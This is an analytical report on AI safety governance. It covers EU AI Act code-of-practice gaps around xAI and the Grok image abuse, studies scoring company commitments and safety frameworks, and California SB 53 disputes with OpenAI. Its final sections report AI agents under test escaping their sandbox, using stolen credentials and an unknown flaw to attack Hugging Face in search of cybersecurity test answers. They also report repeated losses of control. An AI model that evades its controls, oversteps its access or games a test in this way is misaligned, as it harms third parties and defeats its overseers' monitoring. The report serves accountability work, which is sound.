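The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit in charge had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The drafters of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in total implementing the Act. The Commission is recruiting and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may well be the easiest way to learn about omissions that a company hides. Even so, the signatories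 of an open letter summarised by Uuk warn that the most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act applies to internal testing at all. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) sets out the narrow reading. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that a company could test a very dangerous model internally and have no obligations under the Act, provided it never released the model.

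Bloomberg's sources said that an escape might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code also supports a wider reading. Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories should assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and signatories' frameworks must take account of models still in development. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all signed that text.

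However, the code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine companies only for breaking the Act. If courts adopt the narrow reading, companies may face no penalty for breaking the safety chapter's promises about testing before release. xAI's signature on that chapter, the one it accepted in full, would then bind it less than it appears to.

### Where the Grok images fell

On X, users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and the result was public by default. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) analysed 20,000 images that Grok generated on X between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% showed people who looked under 18, not all of them in minimal clothing. Users did not need any tricks to get the images. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for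 the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and by mid-month the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%. AI Forensics inferred that X had added some safeguards, although people could still use Grok to make sexualised images on 20 January. If safeguards could make that much difference within two weeks, xAI could surely have tried them before the scandal.

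The two chapters that xAI refused would have done little to prevent this, because documentation for regulators and a copyright policy don't stop a chatbot from undressing people in images. The Transparency chapter is the more relevant of the two, since its form covers datasets and Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. A truthful entry would not have blocked any images, but it could have helped an investigator.

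The safety chapter, which xAI did sign, is much more relevant. AI Forensics quotes a passage in it about risks from illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. How much this passage required of xAI depends on which part of the chapter it belongs to. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must always treat the risks in Appendix 1.4 as systemic. For the broader types of risk in Appendix 1.1, they list possible risks, analyse them and decide for themselves which are systemic.

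AI Forensics places the passage in Appendix 1.4. It would fit better in Appendix 1.1, which ALLAI (2025) describes as covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. If it belongs there, xAI had to consider the risk of sexualised images but could have concluded that the risk was not systemic, in which case none of the later steps would have applied.

xAI would have had an argument for that conclusion. According to the chapter's drafters, the core of the Act's definition is that a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Undressing a person in a photo doesn't take such a model, because simple "nudification" apps do it too. On the other side, AI Forensics argues that Grok's reach through X should count as well as its computing power. The chapter gives this some support, since Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to consider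 the software into which a model may be integrated. A small app and a chatbot on a platform with more than 500 million users can make the same picture, but the chatbot's reaches far more people. In either case, the first decision about whether the risk counted was xAI's own.

Timing also protected xAI, because the AI Office could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. AI Forensics asked the AI Office to investigate whether xAI had kept its commitments under the code, but the Commission's investigation falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

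That law requires X, as a very large platform, to assess and reduce the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. She argues that Grok belonged in the reports, either as part of X's service or as a related system. By leaving Grok out, X narrowed the scope of its assessment, much as a company can narrow the scope of an ISO certificate. According to AI Forensics, the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own website and apps, where people were making even more explicit material.

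So most of the harm fell partly within the chapter xAI had signed, in an area where the company had a lot of discretion, and partly outside the code. Hardly any fell within the chapters xAI had refused, and a regulator that examined only those chapters would have missed most of the harm.

### Gaps in the code itself

Coverage scores can't show this kind of gap because they measure compliance only with the requirements already listed. Suppose a regulator gives the Transparency and Copyright chapters a weight of 1 each and the safety chapter a weight of 8, and counts a signed chapter as met. xAI's coverage is then 1/3 (33%), and its risk-weighted coverage is 8/10 (80%). A company that signs all three chapters scores 100% on both.

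The code doesn't require companies to block sexualised images of real people. If we add that requirement with a weight of 5 and neither company meets it, risk-weighted coverage falls to 8/15 (53%) for xAI and 10/15 (67%) for the full signatory. The weights are invented, but any positive weight for the new requirement would bring the full signatory's score below 100%, even though its conduct stays the same.

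EU lawmakers eventually added a rule of this kind to the Act. European Newsroom reported that the scandal led Brussels to consider a ban on sexual deepfakes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists a ninth prohibited practice, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate content. The prohibition took effect in December 2026, almost a year after the images spread, and applies to companies whether or not they signed any chapter of the code.

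The law allows for gaps in the code. Samwald and colleagues state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a full signatory can't use its signature as a complete defence. But a gap analysis against the code would miss any harm that the code leaves out. To find those harms, the AI Office has to compare the code with incident reports, complaints and outside research like that of AI Forensics. It plans to review the code at least every two years, and it could start by asking which commitment, if any, should have prevented each serious incident.

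## Two studies that scored companies against their commitments

The EU code has an official list of what each company left out, but voluntary promises and companies' own safety frameworks do not, so researchers have had to work out the omissions themselves. Two studies from 2025 did this for a large part of the industry. One checked whether companies had kept promises they made to the White House, and the other compared safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

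### From eight promises to 30 questions

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on an excerpt from the text. They split the commitment to protect model weights, for example, into three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

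A company earned a point if its own published documents showed, by 31 December 2024, that it had done what the excerpt described. Otherwise it got zero, whether the evidence was thin or missing. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking or otherwise tracing AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
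| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 questions out of 30, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the others had at least 15.

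Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the questions left room for judgement. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments. Companies had promised to protect children, for instance, without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

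### What an equal-weight average hides

Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each earning credit on two of the three questions. Protecting weights matters because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

The overall scores hardly reflect this, because the three questions on protecting model weights make up only a tenth of the total. A company could do nothing to protect its weights and still score 90%. Meta and Amazon tie at 67%, with 20 of the 30 questions met, but Amazon met one of the three on weights and Meta met none. If those three questions counted for half the total, Amazon would fall to 52% and Meta to 37%.

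Public reporting has seven questions because the White House text lists more things to report, not because anyone decided that it matters more than twice as much as protecting model weights. This can happen with any checklist that counts items equally, since a topic affects the score more when its author describes it in more detail.

The 92% for watermarking is high partly because half of the companies received the points despite having no models that produce audio or images. A coverage score would leave those questions out for these companies. Cohere, which makes text models, received points on 13 of 30 questions, or 43%. Without the four on watermarking, it would have received points on 9 of 26, or 35%.

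### Whether a zero means an omission

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to disclose information, so a zero on any other commitment means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had met it. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would score the same as one that leaves its model weights unprotected.

Secrecy about security can also be justified, because a detailed description of defences might help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three questions. That is a good answer for basic disclosures. Anthropic, for example, gave away very little by saying that it has an insider-threat programme. But a regulator would do better to examine in confidence how well the programme works.

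Some commitments also didn't suit the companies that signed them. Several signatories largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The first seven companies signed a version that covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others released by then. Read literally, it would not have applied to a company that never built such a model.

Palantir's results show how much these decisions matter. The 17% average and the count of 11 zeros are based on a score of zero for Palantir on protecting weights, but the detailed score table gives it full marks. Using that score, the average would be 23% and there would be ten zeros. The overall average rounds to 53% either way, another sign that this commitment has little effect on it.

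Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments fit each company's role and state what counts as evidence. They also suggest that companies report what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its commitments to its actions, and with such a page outsiders at least know which claims to check.

### 65 weighted criteria for safety frameworks

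In the second study, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve safety frameworks using 65 criteria derived from established practice in other dangerous industries.

Identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process each count for a quarter of the total. The researchers used their judgement to divide each quarter further. The quarter for treating risks is split evenly between safeguards and monitoring. Within safeguards, 35% goes to security, 35% to preventing misuse and 30% to preventing loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it.

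Measures against loss of control therefore account for 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3.75%, of the total. A framework could leave them out and still score 96%, even though some researchers consider this risk among the most severe. Choosing weights by judgement doesn't prevent the problem that equal weights caused in the White House study. With 65 criteria, almost any single omission will look small in the total. Defence contracting, environmental reporting and nuclear power offer other ways of setting weights.

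Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, had helped write G42's framework. They disclose this, and readers can check the published reasons for G42's scores.

These numbers don't mean that Anthropic deals with a third of the risk from its models. The criteria are deliberately ambitious, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades.

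### The peer ceiling

A low score could mean that a company chose not to do something or that nobody yet knows how to do it. To help tell the two apart, Stelling and colleagues calculated a peer ceiling by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the usual weights.

Auditing, for example, has two equally weighted criteria. Microsoft had the best score for internal audit (50%) and G42 the best for external audit (90%), so a company that matched both scores would average 70%. G42 averaged 57.5% and Microsoft 30%.

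A company that matched the best existing commitment on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from banks and nuclear operators. G42 has a committee of senior managers for AI risk and scored 90% on that criterion, while nine of the other companies scored zero. A company that told a regulator such a committee was impractical would have to explain why G42 has one. In risk analysis, even the best combination reaches only 39%, and some of the methods may not exist yet.

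A low top score is weaker evidence of what companies can do than a high one, though. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Making that promise requires no scientific breakthrough, so the zeros probably reflect a shared reluctance.

A high ceiling can also mislead, because it is based on promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five developers that the study treats as leading in capability. A company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a great deal without having to do much. Carrying out all 65 best practices together may also be harder than carrying out any one of them.

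Defences already in use are better evidence of what is feasible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, sets a minimum standard for safeguards using only defences that developers already run in their products.

### What nearly every framework lacked

Four gaps appeared across most of the industry.

1. Unknown risks. Nine companies had no commitment to look for dangers outside their existing categories, and the other three scored 10% or less.
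2. Risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Every company scored below 25%. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.
3. Measures against loss of control. The median score was 6%, and the frameworks mostly describe research that companies hope to do.
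4. Internal audit. Seven companies scored zero, including OpenAI and Meta.

The missing risk tolerances make the other gaps harder to judge. If a company said it would accept, for example, a one in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, outsiders could ask whether a missing safeguard pushed the risk above that level. When a company says only that risks must be "acceptable", outsiders have no level to compare the risk with.

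The gap on loss of control probably matters most, and it is also the hardest to close, since reliable methods are still an open research problem. But companies could do more now. They can earn credit under the criteria for a plan that specifies when these methods will become necessary and which technical milestones must come first, and no company scored above 25% for its plan.

The gap on unknown risks exists partly because OpenAI dropped an earlier commitment. An early version of its framework set up a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and called its existing list "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that Stelling and colleagues scored had no such workstream, and OpenAI received zero. The peer ceiling uses only current texts, so it is 10% on this point even though OpenAI had once made a stronger commitment. A regulator assessing what is feasible should therefore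 look at old versions as well.

### Commitments that weakened between versions

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while the study was under way. Besides xAI's move from "would" to "may" and the threshold from which DeepMind dropped its "2x" figure, Stelling and colleagues documented several other changes:

- DeepMind had promised that the safety case for a model, a structured argument that it is safe enough, "will be updated". In the next version it "may be updated if deemed necessary".
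- DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".
- DeepMind added a provision that lets it weigh how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. If one company lowers its standards, others can then lower theirs.
- xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on tests of cyberattack skills, and the version published in August no longer contained them.

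The timing of xAI's change looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Grok 4 was the reason. A changelog might have included another reason, but xAI didn't publish one.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies and tracing each commitment from the old text to the new one. Companies had published some account of the changes for eight of the pairs, and xAI had published none for the other four.

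In the eight pairs with an account, companies did not clearly announce 64% of the material changes. That figure includes changes they mentioned only vaguely, for example by naming the topic without saying whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. If vague mentions count as announcements, 30% of the changes were unannounced.

Seventy-five percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure overstates the weakening because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to 48%. Neither percentage measures whether the new commitments matter as much as the ones companies loosened.

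Changes that weakened commitments were unclear more often (70%) than changes that strengthened them (52%). The difference almost disappears on the lenient count, so companies seem to describe weakening changes more vaguely rather than hide them. Zhu doesn't infer intent from this, and the staff who write changelogs may just be keener to describe what they have added.

The exact figures deserve some caution because AI models did much of the coding and no second person independently checked Zhu's decisions. When two other models recoded a sample, they agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker but rather poorly on whether the company had announced the change clearly. However, the old and new wording of the main examples is public, so anyone can check those.

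### What changed in 2026

By September 2026, six of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues had replaced the version that the researchers scored. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and added a separate governance document. Anthropic's 34% therefore describes a text that the company no longer uses. These are some of the weakenings that Zhu found in the new versions:

| Company | Month in 2026 | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Announced? |
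|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Changelog mentions "adjusting" the timing |
| Anthropic | February | Keep a list of further capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | None | No |
| Meta | April | Do not release a high-risk model | Deploy it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Yes |
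| xAI | June | Deploy a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a set test | A general standard of acceptable risk, with no figure | No changelog |
| Naver | July | Aim to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Assessments before and after launch | Yes, in a press release |

Not every revision went this way. In April, DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, added eleven and weakened six. Meta's new framework contains 57 additions. Its change on high-risk models is milder than it first appears, because the old framework already required the company to reduce the risk to moderate.

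The revisions also affect the peer ceiling. Anthropic and Naver scored highest on how often they test their models, at 100% and 90%, partly because both promised new tests whenever a model improved by a set amount. Both have since dropped that trigger. They may have found it unworkable, which would mean the old ceiling was too high, or they may have wanted more freedom. The overall ceiling would barely change, because testing frequency makes up only 1.25% of the total score.

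xAI's silence raises a legal question. The company could meet the EU code's changelog requirement by sending one to the AI Office without publishing it. But California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a justification for any material modification. Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's June revision and found no public explanation for any of them.

A justification might not show what changed, though. Anthropic published a long explanation with version 3.0 of its policy but did not clearly announce 58 of the 86 material changes. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

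Companies could do most of this work with little effort by publishing a marked-up copy of the old text. Anthropic does this for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. The AI Office can compare the texts without these copies, because the code's signatories send it every new version.

### Frameworks as tools for learning

A company could reply that its framework is meant to help staff work out how to manage risks that nobody has managed before, not to serve as a contract, and that it should change as they learn. A firm promise made too early might commit the company to the wrong test or safeguard, and managers might then be tempted to interpret the evidence so that the promise never applies. Stelling and colleagues take this view seriously and conclude that current frameworks suit internal learning better than outside accountability.

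This is a reasonable defence of loose wording but a poor one of unexplained changes. A company that revises its framework because it has learned something can say what it learned, and other companies would benefit from knowing.

The defence is also getting weaker as frameworks gain legal force. California, for example, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But such fines also give companies a reason to promise less, since a company can't violate a commitment it never made. A regulator that punishes broken promises therefore needs minimum requirements for every framework.

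### Newer scorecards and the limits of documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the best-known scorecard of the year, covers much more than frameworks. A panel of experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, and no company did better than a C+. On a scale where a C is about 2, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

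Since the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Meta could rise in the ranking despite weakening or dropping one of its most important promises because the overall grade averages over many other things.

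The scorecards also rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above DeepMind because Meta's framework contained firmer commitments, while the index placed DeepMind above Meta. Both could be right, since the index also covers what companies do outside their frameworks, so anyone who cites a score should say what it measures.

Both 2025 studies relied on documents, which made a large difference to Amazon's results. In the White House study, Amazon met one of the three questions on protecting model weights. In the framework study, it had the best score of the twelve companies for security measures, 74%, because its framework described its encryption and other protections over nearly three pages. Amazon published that framework in February 2025, just after the first study's cut-off date. It may have improved its security in the meantime, but it runs one of the world's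 largest cloud businesses and almost certainly had most of those protections already.

The opposite error, a high score for promises a company doesn't keep, is more worrying, and outsiders have had little chance to check for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few external assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standardised audits. Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December. Those auditors could start with the commitments that scored highest on paper and ask for records showing whether the companies kept them.

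## OpenAI and its own framework under California law

Most of the promises in a company's safety framework are voluntary, but California can fine a large developer for breaking them. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires these developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Early disputes over what this means have centred on OpenAI. In February and September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. In November the state's Attorney General sued the company over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out during internal tests.

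### What SB 53 requires

AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish a framework, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The framework must set out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the threshold for these at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, such as from a new biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. The framework must also cover internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response, and the company must review it every year.

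When a company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results in the report and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A system card, OpenAI's name for a model card, can serve as the report. The company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

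SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, though according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it exempts statements made in good faith. According to the same analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement to publicly disclose assessments of the risks from companies' own internal use of their models.

California has no routine way to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also finds that the law does not require an independent audit.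 Brookings says a framework must include independent assessments, but this seems to mean that a company must explain how it uses outside assessors, not that it has to hire any.

### The incentive to promise less

In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, on the arrangement: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The law lists the topics a company must address, but the company decides how much to promise on each one.

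Suppose ten safeguards apply to two companies. One promises all ten and keeps nine, so it has 90% coverage but has broken the law once. The other promises four and keeps all four, so it has not broken the law, even though its coverage is 40%.

The fine is too small to give companies much reason to delete promises, or to honor the ones they make. If a company sees a 10% chance of breaking a promise, and expects to pay the maximum fine of $1 million if it does, deleting the promise saves it $100,000 on average. The maximum is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. Restoring the $10 million maximum would make both incentives ten times as strong. Bad publicity probably matters more to companies of this size, and it can discourage very thin frameworks as well as broken promises.

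OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The company writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, so it could consult nobody and still comply with that sentence. The framework also contains firmer promises, such as publishing a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update, and not deploying a model if OpenAI judges its remaining risk too high.

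### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California's law inspired the other two.

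For OpenAI, the main difference between California's law and New York's is in reporting accidents. In California, a company has 15 days to report most incidents in which losing control of a model leads to injury or damage, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* found that California lawmakers had narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. The bill New York's legislature passed required a report even if serious harm was only possible. It also had stiffer fines and covered models derived from the most advanced ones. That comparison predates the New York governor's signature, so the final law may be closer to California's.

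### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed safeguard

The Midas Project's first complaint was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), the framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

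OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. It believed the model lacked this autonomy, so it concluded the safeguards didn't apply.

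The dispute is about whether OpenAI was required to apply the safeguards. It skipped a requirement if a high cyber rating is enough to trigger them, but not if the rating counts only together with autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as safety policy. A model that loses track of its task after an hour has less opportunity for sabotage than one that can work alone for days. The company also explained its reason publicly, which most developers don't do when they leave something out. However, it published the clarification with the model instead of revising the framework first.

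The evidence for the exclusion was also uncertain. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts, and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The framework OpenAI published three months later describes a more cautious approach, in which OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Had OpenAI applied the same rule to the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, it might well have needed the extra safeguards.

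The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the case did reach a court, the ambiguity would probably help OpenAI. Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, and a company that adopts a plausible reading of its own vague sentence can argue that it made any misleading statement in good faith.

### Two frameworks for one company

OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework alongside the new framework. It writes that the new document meets "baseline legal requirements", while the older one also covers practices that go beyond the law.

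If only the new document is binding under SB 53, OpenAI could break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without facing the law's penalty for violating a framework, though the ban on misleading statements might still apply. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to separate the two, since California and the EU use legal definitions that differ from those in the older document. But outsiders have to work out which document a promise belongs to before they can check whether it is enforceable.

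### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September complaint concerned the new framework, in which OpenAI names four kinds of systemic risk. OpenAI defines tiers from 1 to 3 for three of them, based on how dangerous a model's abilities are.

| Risk | Tiers defined | How OpenAI describes its approach |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 3 | Measurable thresholds that it uses in decisions |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3 | Tests mainly for biological threats, because they could be the most severe |
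| Loss of control | 3 | Exploratory, except for risks from AI that improves itself |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Exploratory, and possibly better handled by monitoring after release |

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini found no tiers in any of the three system cards and no sections corresponding to the four risks. OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. The watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026.

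OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is looser than the commitment Forlini describes, to assign every new model a tier for each of the four risks. The framework doesn't define any tiers for manipulation, so no manipulation tier could be missing. In the section on model reporting, OpenAI promises to document the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which it equates with California's transparency report, and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere. That section doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing a tier by name.

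So OpenAI can reasonably defend the missing labels, but it would have more trouble defending missing results. SB 53 requires a summary of each catastrophic-risk assessment and its results. OpenAI's framework states that the company currently estimates how likely and how severe harm would be for three of the risks, including loss of control. If it made those estimates for Astra, it had results to summarise.

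Readers lose little from the missing cyber tier because they can roughly infer it from OpenAI's rating under its older framework. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under that framework, the Preparedness Framework, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. This is close to the newer framework's description of tier 3. If the Midas Project is right, the older framework has no rating for loss of control, so readers can't infer that tier in the same way.

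OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. OpenAI thus explained why it used the older ratings, but not where readers should look for the assessment of loss of control.

Test results elsewhere in the system cards, such as those on deception, might count as a summary of that risk. OpenAI could also argue that publishing a tier from a scale it still considers exploratory would mislead people, though it could have included that warning. A regulator could ask for the internal assessment of Astra to find out whether OpenAI withheld a result or never did the assessment, which would be much more serious.

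### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to the Attorney General's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

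Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face said it found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that he had never seen a language model act so autonomously in a cyber operation.

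The attack fell in an area that OpenAI's framework only partly covers. OpenAI applies its risk assessment to released models, but it includes internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An agent that breaks out of its test environment is surely getting around oversight. But OpenAI doesn't define "some cases", and it could argue that a model under test hasn't been deployed, even internally.

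State officials didn't treat the attack as a reportable incident either, saying it did not meet SB 53's threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). According to Mission Local, the law also didn't cover several similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or an earlier one in May in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

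Other parts of the framework may apply. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes evading a developer's controls, which is what the agents did. The framework's security section has no exception for unreleased models. In it, OpenAI writes that "environments are continuously monitored" and that models run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with restricted outgoing connections by default.

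The escape doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise to have a sandbox, which is easier to keep than a promise that nothing will escape from it. In August the company acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls designed to isolate them from the internet, so it did have such controls.

The promise of continuous monitoring is harder to reconcile with what happened. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI may have been monitoring other things, or its staff may have missed an alert, and an investigator would need the logs to find out which.

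### Whether the harm arose in the gap

Most of the harm from Grok's images had little to do with the chapters of the EU code that xAI had refused to sign. OpenAI's case looks different because the attack involved loss of control during internal testing, where OpenAI's public commitments are weakest. The framework covers internal use only in some cases, the loss-of-control tiers are mostly exploratory, and the Preparedness Framework reportedly has no loss-of-control category.

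The gap was also foreseeable when OpenAI wrote the framework. KQED notes that researchers had warned for years that AI systems could do unintended things, and that developers knew a model might try to break out of a sandbox.

According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to California investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count is a poor measure of how much risk the gap contains. Developers often remove safeguards in tests to find out what a model can do, which makes escapes more likely. Released models may cause fewer such incidents because the framework covers them. None of the known incidents came close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the scale of harm the framework is supposed to prevent.

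Publishing the missing tiers would probably not have stopped the attack. A system card comes out with a finished model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions. Before testing them, OpenAI would have needed to assess whether its test environment could contain those models to reduce the risk of an attack.

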